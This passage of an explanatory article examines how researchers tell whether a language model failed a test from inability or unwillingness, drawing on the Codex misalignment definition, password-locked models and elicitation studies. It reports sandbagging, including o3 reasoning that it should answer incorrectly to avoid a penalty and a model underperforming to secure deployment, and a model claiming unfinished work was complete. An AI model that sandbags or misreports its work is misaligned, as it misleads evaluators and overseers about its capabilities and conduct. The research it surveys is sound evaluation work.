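# Using small interventions to tell whether an AI model failed from inability or unwillingness

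## What is the difference between a model that cannot and one that will not?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers, governments and independent researchers test these models to find out what they can do, such as write working software or help someone build a weapon. A low score often reflects low ability, but a model can also fail because something in its training or in the test keeps a skill from showing. To find out which it is, researchers often try a small intervention, such as rewording the prompt (the text they give the model), adding a few worked examples, or training the model briefly on a little extra data, and see whether the score rises. How to interpret a rise depends on what "can" and "will" mean for a machine, and on how many different causes lead to the same wrong answer.

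### Many causes for one wrong answer

Suppose a researcher shows a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", asks which is better English, and tells it to reply with 1 or 2. The model replies 2.

Perhaps it has simply not learned how English verbs agree with their subjects. That is the obvious reading.

But the test requires more than grammar, because the model also has to make an explicit judgment about two numbered sentences and report it as a digit. Researchers can avoid that demand by leaving out the question and measuring the probability that the model assigns to each sentence. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability, in grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models scored lower on the demanding versions, and the gap was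 widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less training data. A failed test is therefore least reliable as evidence of inability for these models, which also fail most often.

Training may also have taught the model to answer worse than it could. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. On dangerous subjects, training may have taught the model to refuse. Graders score a refusal as a failure, whether the model declines outright or stops engaging without explanation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call these hard and soft refusals.

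A model may also fail a test by sandbagging, which means performing below its ability because of a trained or strategic tendency to do so. Kirgis and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning in which o3, an OpenAI model, wrote that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". How much of such a failure to attribute to the model depends on the set-up. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes an experiment in which the model was following standing instructions to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might supply dangerous information. In a second experiment, the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and stated that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and its written reasoning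 mentioned the need to underperform. Nobody had instructed it to do so, although the prompt supplied both the goal and the reason.

Or the 2 was an accident. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can bring a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error has this character. They put each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split the error in two:

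error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency toward one particular wrong answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Variance as a share of total error ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when none of its mistakes are consistent. This share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Asking again is therefore an easy way to rule out bad luck, but it is much less useful for telling the other causes apart. Hägele and colleagues interpret failures dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but the measure can't establish that by itself. A model that has learned a false rule of grammar will answer 2 thirty times out of thirty, and a model that is holding back may do the same. A model that knows no grammar may just guess, so its answers would vary.

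Sometimes a model fails because of a defect in the test. Kirgis and colleagues checked by hand the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model handles flight bookings for a simulated customer, and found defects in 25 of them. In one task, a software error led the grader to mark correct actions as wrong. Their survey of other tests includes a scoring bug that understated the ability of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and several cases where supplying a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar review of 6,390 test transcripts, which found both refusals and faults in tool use.

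Even a full record may not show whether a model was unable or unwilling to answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, drew 4,012 responses from a range of models. Human graders gave zero to all 41 blank responses, six of which came from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The logs show that it made three attempts at each of those six questions and produced no text, but they do not fully explain why.

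### What training and prompting do

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. It may well follow one exam question with another, since exam papers list questions one after another.

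Prompting changes the model's input text but not its weights. A zero-shot prompt only states the task. A few-shot prompt first gives some demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done correctly. A chain-of-thought prompt asks for intermediate steps before the answer, which changes the instruction and also lets the model do more computation.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to imitate the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires no example responses, but if the model never produces a good attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,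 the grader is a second model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers use this method, among others, to turn a base model into an assistant that answers politely and refuses some requests.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to adjust every weight. The best-known method for training fewer weights, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add to it the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in the thin tables, about 0.4% of the original count.

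### Having a capability and showing it

A capability is something a model can do under some reasonable prompt or condition, even if it doesn't do it by default. This follows from two definitions that Greenblatt and colleagues call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it when given some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability.

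Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, because any French word the model gets right must have come from the model. A prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not fair, because any model able to look things up would succeed. The first prompt can bring out a latent capability, one the model already had but did not show under the original test. Researchers call this elicitation. The second prompt supplies the missing knowledge. It is unclear whether prompts between these two are fair, such as one with ten dictionary entries or a rule for recognising cognates, and the definition does not include a measure of how much help is too much.

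The definition has two other consequences. First, it is much easier to prove that a model possesses a skill than that it lacks one, because a single successful prompt proves possession, while a better prompt might still exist however many have failed. Second, the definition covers only prompts, so a model does not count as possessing a skill that an hour of fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt would, even though anyone who holds the weights could exploit it. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this. They needed the distinction for an experiment with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

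The idea is older than language models. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, the knowledge underlying an ability, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms without assuming anything about knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can be present without the other. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people doubt whether language models' successes show competence but accept their failures as evidence that they lack it.

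They name several things that can make a competent model fail. One is the demands of the test, as with the two sentences above. They also cite a study in which people beat language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested clauses, after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Another obstacle is too little computation. An experimental model called Huginn was given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because certain items were too big to fit, and had to name the items. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct "glow sticks" after more, with the same weights and the same question. A third is interference. A small network trained on modular addition can contain a general method for the sum and still get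 new sums wrong because memorised answers interfere with it.

Not everyone accepts the distinction for machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that when language models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance in what it does when prompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this difference. A base model may be unable to respond in the format of a particular false-belief test (a test of whether one can follow what another person wrongly believes) and yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible endings. Katzir's position is hard to maintain for cases like that one or Huginn's, but it is a useful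 warning, because anyone allowed to appeal to ideal conditions without limit can explain away every failure.

### Success if it tried

According to a long-standing philosophical analysis of human ability, a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this analysis to machines in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for this condition on the output's explanation, and say their account doesn't depend on whether the word is apt.

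"Reliably" excludes lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses the same idea with two numerical thresholds. Below the lower one, which is near zero, a correct answer is practically impossible for the model. Above the higher one, the model solves the task dependably. Many tasks fall in between, so "can" and "cannot" are the ends of a scale.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model asked for 23 + 34 is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, its reply of 57 is correct, but it would give the same reply with 24 in place of 23, so it is not attempting addition. An evaluator following their procedure runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the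 outputs that were not attempts, and counts successes among the rest. This excludes refusals, so if a model rarely attempts the task, most of the evidence is lost.

On this account, a few-shot prompt can get the model to attempt the intended task instead of some other one, while a chain-of-thought prompt raises its chance of success when it makes the attempt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly changes which tasks the model attempts, and for most capabilities it doesn't change how likely the model is to succeed if it tries. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. This evidence is strongest when the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

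The account has gaps. If safety training ensured that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, the model would still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and sketch a fix, which requires that the model be at all likely to take some action that leads to success. The simple test also has trouble with sandbagging. A model that works out each sum correctly and then adds one will answer 58, then 59 when 23 is changed to 24, and its answers won't change when the question is reworded. It passes both parts of the test, so it looks like a model that is trying to add but can't. The better explanation is that it adds correctly and then spoils the answer, but the evaluator has to think of that possibility first.

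### What "unwilling" can mean

Distinguishing inability from unwillingness does not require settling the dispute over whether language models have intentions. "Unwilling" can mean that the model has the capability but some regular tendency in its behaviour keeps it from using that capability on the task. OpenAI researchers defined misalignment in much the same way in 2021 for Codex, their code-writing model. A model's own explanation of its failure is weak evidence, since some models write "can't" where "won't" would be accurate.

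Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and show how they differ from capabilities mathematically. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too little and too much can. So they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

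P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. As u goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1, leaving the curve for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, though either may be able to do the arithmetic. The researchers pushed six families of models toward one extreme or the other on four such tendencies, including caution about risk. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone. "Unwilling" therefore needs to mean little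 more than having a measurable tendency, separate from skill, that helps predict failure.

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. A model that lacks a skill needs more or better training, or a tool that does the job for it. If the model has the skill but doesn't use it, a clearer prompt may be enough. If the model still tends not to use the skill, developers have to change whatever in the training produced that tendency, and more training in the skill itself may not help.

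The risks differ too. Hägele and colleagues compare inconsistent failures to industrial accidents and distinguish them from the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. For dangerous skills, the serious mistake is to take an unwilling model for an incapable one. The developer releases the model as harmless, and someone later finds a prompt or a little fine-tuning that brings out the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that underestimating models in this way could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions.

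Evaluators can also mistake inability for unwillingness, an error that gets less attention. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from four small models. The answers contained no harmful help, so they looked like good behaviour, but only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model deflected over the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among the larger models in the audit, most such answers were real refusals. An evaluator who credited the small models with caution would be relying on behaviour that may disappear as soon as their Hindi improves.

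## What follows when a small change fixes a failure?

If a model fails a test and then passes with three worked examples in the prompt, that doesn't prove it could do the task all along. What fixes a failure doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Doctors sometimes reason from a treatment to a cause too, and they can make the same mistake, since aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a shortage of aspirin.

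Written out in full, the argument about models looks like this:

1. The model fails a task.
2. After a small intervention, it succeeds.
3. The intervention was too small to teach the skill.
4. Therefore the model already had the skill, in latent form.
5. The user wanted the model to use the skill, and the model could tell.
6. No other obstacle, such as a confusing question or too little computation, explains the failure.
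7. Therefore the model was aimed at something other than what the user wanted.

Two inferences are needed to conclude from a successful change that the model's objective was wrong. The first is that the model already had the skill, and the second is that it failed to use the skill because of its objective. We observe only the failure and the later success, so each inference needs separate support.

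Suppose a hundred examples of Latin translation raise a model's score from 10% to 80%. If the examples contain the vocabulary used in the test, the model may have learned the words from them, so the improvement doesn't show that it could already translate. If the examples contain none of that vocabulary and only make clear that each answer belongs on a single line, the model probably could already translate, and the problem was that the test's instructions didn't make the format clear. A developer who blamed the low score on the model's objective would then retrain the model unnecessarily.

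### The Codex definition

The first explicit statement of this argument for language models seems to be in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex (not the coding agent that now has the same name). Chen, Tworek and colleagues made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They wanted to find problems that would persist or get worse as models improved. An aligned model was usually defined as one that intends to do what its user wants, but they thought it was unclear what "intends" would mean for a program that continues text. So they replaced that definition with conditions that an experimenter can check.

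They count a model as capable of a task X if it has the capacity to do X, even a latent one, and they give two signs that are enough to show this:

- Some technique gets the model to do X by using what is already in it. Their examples are prompt engineering, fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, and "model surgery", meaning direct changes to the model's internals.
- The model can do some other task Y, and we know that it has to do X in order to do Y.

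Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. If the model lacks the ability, they call it "incompetent" instead. They acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

The capability test is partly circular. It allows techniques that bring out latent abilities but not those that add new ones, and an experimenter can't tell from a higher score which kind was used. The limit on data helps less than it seems to. If pretraining used a trillion tokens, a limit of one thousandth still allows a billion, or about ten thousand books of 100,000 tokens each, which could include every textbook on the subject of the test.

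Other definitions are stricter. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The capability must also survive small changes of wording, so one lucky prompt isn't enough. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition also excludes fine-tuning. The Codex definition allows it, so anyone using that definition has to say how much fine-tuning is too much.

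### Three good examples or three bad ones

Codex learned by predicting the next token in code that people had written, and much of that code contains mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore expected it to continue buggy code with more buggy code, no matter how well it could program.

To test this, the researchers used 158 problems from HumanEval, their collection of hand-written programming exercises. Each exercise describes a function in words and includes tests that check whether the code works. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then put three solved problems before each problem they gave Codex, drawn at random from those 30 but never including the problem being tested. All three solutions were correct in one condition and buggy in another, and a further condition had no examples. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is,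 was low, at 0.2.

The bugs were easy to miss. One function was supposed to list the planets that orbit between two given planets. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns an empty list instead of Venus, without an error message, because the code handles only the case where the planet nearer the Sun is named first.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding an instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped a little, but most of the gap remained. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so its ordinary score understated what it could do even when the prompt contained no bugs.

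The improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the skill. The intervention only swapped three buggy solutions for three correct ones, and all of them were for other problems, so they couldn't supply the answer. A model is also very unlikely to learn to program from three short functions.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that the gap grows with model size because larger models are better at picking up the link between earlier bugs and later ones. That may be right, but a gap measured in percentage points would tend to grow anyway. In the ordinary test, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on its first try and the smallest solved 2%, so the smallest model's score could fall by at most 2 points.

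### Was the model just thrown off?

Chen and colleagues themselves raised a rival explanation. The buggy prompt may have been so unlike anything in the training data that it disrupted Codex, leaving it unable to write the good code it could write after good examples. If so, the experiment showed that Codex's ability was fragile.

They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common bugs, such as single-character typos and loops that run one time too many. This argument about the training data is reasonable, but they did not test it.

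Later experiments give the rival explanation some support. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the unfinished function that the model had to complete. On one set of problems, the models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% at the first attempt without the bug, and between 0.5% and 3.1% with it. The paper suggests two possible causes. The models may have overlooked the small change and written the usual ending, or they may have reacted to the bug but failed to find a workaround, since workarounds are rare in good code. The second would be a form of inability. But completing a faulty function is harder than ignoring faulty code nearby, so even a drop this large doesn't show that Codex was unable to do the easier task.

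Models can also reproduce a bug that is nowhere in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took real Java programs with known bugs that had since been fixed. They gave seven models the code up to the line that had once been wrong and asked them to continue. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these lines right, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones. The models had probably seen the old versions in training. Bug-prone lines may be harder, which would explain the lower score but not so many exact matches. Exposure in training explains the Codex results less well, because the Codex problems were hand-written and the same problems appeared in every condition.

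Five years after the Codex paper, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether bad code merely disorients a model. The study gave coding agents, which are models that can explore a project, edit its files and run programs, 20 pairs of tasks built from real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. All five agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went from 91% to 42%.

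In another part of the study, the agents wrote new web applications alongside existing ones whose security flaws the researchers controlled. The agents' code became less secure when the existing applications had flaws that could also occur in the new one. When those flaws could not occur in the new application, security changed little and in no consistent direction, even if the agents were told to follow the existing style. If bad code had merely confused the agents, they should have done worse in both cases. The results fit pattern-following much better, but the evidence is limited because even the relevant flaws had only a modest effect in this setting. Without the style instruction, they lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications present.

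The same worry arises when fine-tuning, rather than the prompt, makes a model behave badly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can leave a model less able to recall a fact or resist a misleading user, which raises its measured rate of misalignment even if its dispositions haven't changed. The paper flags any model whose score on ability tests falls more than five percentage points below the original's. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes a similar check because "a damaged model can read as misaligned on any evaluation". Its misaligned models stayed within about one point of the original on a test of general knowledge, but they scored five to eight points lower than a comparison model at following instructions. Their behaviour therefore isn't explained by lost knowledge, though a weaker grasp of instructions might explain some of it.

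### Could the model tell what the user wanted?

Even if Codex could write better code, the definition also requires that it be able to tell when the user wanted better code. Chen and colleagues assumed, without trying it, that a little fine-tuning would get the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

The assumption is plausible, but the instruction had little effect on Codex, possibly because a model trained to continue code files did not treat a comment in the file as a request. Fine-tuning Codex to detect the instruction might reveal that it could already do so, or might teach it to. The experiment avoided this ambiguity when it tested programming skill, but not for the skill of recognising what the user wants.

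Developers build newer tools to follow instructions, but instructions only partly fix the failures in these tools too. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor on files containing faulty code that had been disabled by turning it into a comment. Telling the assistants to ignore the disabled code reduced defects by no more than 21.84%. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, warnings about existing bugs or a general reminder about security narrowed the gap between secure and insecure projects to between 11 and 32 percentage points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure projects and 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

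These agents can almost certainly understand a request for secure code, but they might still fail to see that a particular line is insecure. To check, Sun and colleagues had each agent review the vulnerable code it had written and say whether it contained any bugs. On average, the three agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of reviews. When asked in a separate branch of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time.

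This comes closer than the Codex paper did to showing that a model can tell good output from bad. It isn't conclusive, because asking about bugs gives the agent a new task, and it may find a flaw in finished code that it would not have noticed while writing. The agents also seldom mentioned the possible flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did so in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and the other four agents did so less often or never. In the three reviews out of ten where the agent missed the flaw, inability remains a good explanation.

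A single question can be a small intervention. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 would leave parts of a large, loosely specified job undone and report that it had finished. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. The question contains no information about how to do the job, so it can hardly have taught the model anything. But the question corrected only the report. The model could evidently tell, once asked, that work remained, but this doesn't show whether it could have done that work. The essay acknowledges that for many of its examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability.

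### Objections to the definition

When researchers discussed the Codex definition online, one of several objections was that users want more than one thing at a time. A user may prefer working code to buggy code, other things being equal, but also want code that is short, clear and easy to change. If a model produces a clumsy program that works and an elegant one with a small bug, it has not obviously ignored the user's wishes by offering the elegant one. To call the model misaligned, one would have to show that it could have satisfied those wishes better overall, and that it understood how the user would trade them off.

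A defender of the definition agreed that it contains an unstated "all else being equal", but doubted that this would change many conclusions about the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the answer that the user likes best and B every worse answer. The objection matters little for the Codex experiment, since hardly anyone asks for a function that returns the wrong planets. It matters more in Sun and colleagues' study, where a user could reasonably want the agent to follow a project's conventions, and the agent has to work out when security should override them.

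Another objection concerned the second sign of capability, where a model shows it can do X by doing some Y that requires X. The critic argued that nobody can know from outside that Y requires X. For example, adding three-digit numbers seems to require adding single digits, but a model might produce the whole sum by a procedure with no separable part that could answer "what is 7 + 5?" Its success would then show that it contains enough information to add single digits, but not that it can do so on request.

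According to the reply, one does have to assume something about the model's internals, but there is a reason to keep the clause. A model might use knowledge in making plans that it can't report, however much anyone prompts or fine-tunes it, just as people can rely on things they know subconsciously. A definition that counted only what prompting and fine-tuning can bring out would miss this knowledge, even though what the model can use is what matters to someone worried about being outwitted.

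Later work makes it possible to test part of the link between two tasks. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, starts from a diagram of which tasks depend on which. It then measures success on a task in three situations: with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite tasks supplied, and with false answers supplied. Written as a formula, the capability of a model on task Xᵢ is

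Cap(Xᵢ; a) = P(Xᵢ = 1 | do(A = a))

where Xᵢ = 1 means success, A is the state of the prerequisites, and "do" means that the experimenter sets that state instead of merely observing it. If false answers to X drag down performance on Y, the model is using what it has been told about X. This still doesn't establish that it works out X for itself when nobody supplies the answer, and the researchers have to declare the prerequisites in advance.

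The most damaging gap was that "small" had no precise definition. One reader asked whether fine-tuning a model on some task and comparing its accuracy before and after would count as measuring misalignment. The answer was that it would only if the training was minimal enough to reveal what the model knew without adding anything, but nobody in the discussion had a precise definition of "minimal" either. Without one, two people can look at the same rise in score and disagree about whether the training elicited an ability or taught it. Proposals for measuring how much a fine-tune taught came later.

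A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter also objected to the word "misaligned". Shah had liked the experiment because it seemed to show a model that "knows" how to do what we want but isn't "motivated" to do it. The commenter replied that a model trained to find the most probable continuation is behaving as intended when it continues buggy code with more bugs. Shah answered that what mattered was whether the model solved the user's problem, not the purpose of its training, and the commenter later accepted the term. Shah has the stronger argument as far as users are concerned, but "aimed at the wrong thing" may mean no more than that training rewarded continuing text and the user wanted working code. The experiment gives no reason to suppose that Codex had a goal of its own.

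### Barnes's proposals

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, later proposed measuring misalignment across many kinds of task by counting how often a model is "obviously" not doing as well as it can. Paid reviewers would judge the model's outputs using a list of what it can and cannot do. The count would give upper and lower bounds, with doubtful cases in between.

Barnes's rule for prompts helps decide which changes count as small. If a better prompt fixes the failure, that is evidence of misalignment as long as the prompt adds no information that would help a human do the task better. Rephrasing a question about the capital of Mongolia as a passage to complete would pass, because a person who doesn't know the answer won't learn it from the new phrasing. Adding a list of capitals would fail, because the person could look up the answer. The rule is harder to apply to worked examples,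 which can also help people, and it doesn't cover fine-tuning.

Other proposals adapted the Codex experiment. In a trivia quiz, for instance, the researcher could replace correct answers in the prompt with common misconceptions and see whether the model then gets unrelated questions wrong. Barnes also suggested collecting judgments of whether a model's outputs met the user's intent, fine-tuning the model on a small set of these judgments, and then measuring how often it produces outputs that it classifies as failures. That would partly test the Codex paper's assumption that the model can tell what the user wants. The researcher would still need to check that the fine-tuning had not taught the model to recognize failures.

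The lists of abilities were a weak point because they go out of date. In 2021, Barnes thought the largest language models were unlikely to be able to do mental arithmetic beyond a few digits or logic beyond a few steps. Anyone applying that list today would blame inability for many failures that current models could avoid.

### How much a fix proves

When a small change improves a model's performance, the experimenter has to decide how far to change their mind about why it failed. Probability theory gives a clear answer if they are willing to put numbers on three things, as the following example illustrates.

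Suppose an experimenter thinks, before intervening, that there is a 30% chance the skill is latent. If it is, the intervention has a 90% chance of bringing it out. If the skill is absent, assume for now that the score still has a 5% chance of rising. Out of 1,000 such failures, the skill is latent in 300, and the intervention fixes 270 of them. The skill is absent in the other 700, and the intervention fixes 35 of those. So 270 of the 305 fixes, or about 89%, come from a latent skill.

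Now suppose the intervention is a longer fine-tune that teaches an absent skill 60% of the time. It still fixes 270 of the cases where the skill was latent, but it also fixes 420 of the cases where the skill was absent. Only 270 of the 690 fixes, about 39%, come from a latent skill. Although the experimenter sees the same improvement, it is now more likely than not that the model learned the skill during the experiment.

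The general rule is

odds after the fix = odds before × P(fix | latent) / P(fix | absent)

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is 90/5 = 18 in the careful experiment and 90/60 = 1.5 in the other. Similarly, a doctor can learn about the cause of chest pain from whether an antacid relieves it, but only because antacids relieve heartburn and do little for heart pain.

The starting estimate matters as well. With the chance of bringing out a latent skill held at 90%, the probability that the skill was latent, given that the change worked, comes out as follows:

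| Chance that the change works without the skill | Starting estimate 5% | Starting estimate 30% | Starting estimate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5% | 49% | 89% | 98% |
| 60% | 7% | 39% | 78% |
| 90% | 5% | 30% | 70% |

In the bottom row, the intervention works equally well whether or not the model already had the skill, so the experimenter learns nothing from its success. The left-hand column shows that surprising claims need stronger evidence. If it was very unlikely that a small model could do advanced chemistry, the chance that it already could is only about even after a success, even when the intervention would rarely teach chemistry. A second success with similar training data adds much less evidence than the first, because if the data taught the skill once, they will probably teach it again.

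These figures concern only whether the model has the latent skill. To get the probability that a wrong objective caused the failure, the experimenter has to multiply each figure by the chance that a wrong objective, rather than a confusing test or some other obstacle, kept the skill from showing. If that chance is one half, 89% becomes about 44%, and 39% becomes about 20%. Only evidence about the objective itself can raise that chance, and a larger rise in the score is not such evidence.

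The chance that the change would have succeeded without the skill therefore deserves the most careful estimate. It includes success through teaching, lucky guesses, leaked answers and shortcuts in the test. If the experimenter starts with a 30% estimate that the model has the latent skill, this chance must be below about 39% for the skill to be the likelier explanation, and below about 2% for the experimenter to be 95% sure. For a skill as broad as programming, a change that uses three correct solutions to unrelated problems could plausibly meet the 2% limit. A change that uses a thousand examples of the tested task might not meet even the 39% limit, though it could raise the score just as much.

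## What can a better prompt or a few examples show?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't teach the model anything that lasts beyond the conversation. That makes success after changing the prompt easier to interpret than success after fine-tuning. But a prompt can still supply missing knowledge, as a French-English dictionary would in a translation test.

CL-bench shows how much a prompt can supply. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,899 tasks that depend on material largely absent from training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of a new product. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the material in the prompt and less than 1% without it. In the legal tasks, for example, the prompt supplied the invented laws, and the model already had some ability to read a rule and apply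 it, though that ability was far from perfect. A later analysis of the same test, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its accompanying material, so missing information explains few of the remaining failures.

### Would the new prompt help a person?

Barnes's rule excludes any prompt that would also help a human do the task better. It works best if we imagine a human who already understands the request, because any help the prompt gives must then be about how to do the task.

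Rewording a prompt usually passes, but some rewordings contain a clue. Asking "Where does this proof go wrong?" instead of "Is this proof correct?" reveals that the proof has a mistake. Barnes also allows changes to settings such as the sampling temperature, which add no words to the prompt.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a less clear case. The request contains no facts about the problem, but people also do better at long division when they write out the working. The prompt fails the rule if we ask only whether a person would improve, but passes if we ask whether the person has learned anything about the task. The second reading is more useful because the model produces every intermediate step itself. Success shows that the model can solve the problem when it has room to write, though perhaps not without that room. If the first prompt demanded an immediate answer, a shortage of computation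 is enough to explain the failure, and we don't need to assume the model had the wrong objective.

A prompt that adds facts or a method fails the rule. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a prompt that explains how to find each move from its number. When the number is written in binary, the position of the last 1 gives the disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Few people know this trick, and it removes the need to plan. A model that succeeds with this prompt can follow the method, but it may have been unable to solve the puzzle without it.

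When a prompt contains several kinds of help, experimenters can test each one separately. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated a grammar book's explanations from its translated sentences to find out which a model uses. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, found that grammar explanations improved translation only slightly.

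Worked examples are the hardest change to judge, because an example can show what the user wants, how to do it, or both. The three examples in the Codex experiment easily satisfy the rule because they solve unrelated problems, but a student might learn the whole method from three solved problems of exactly the same type.

### Recognising a task or learning it

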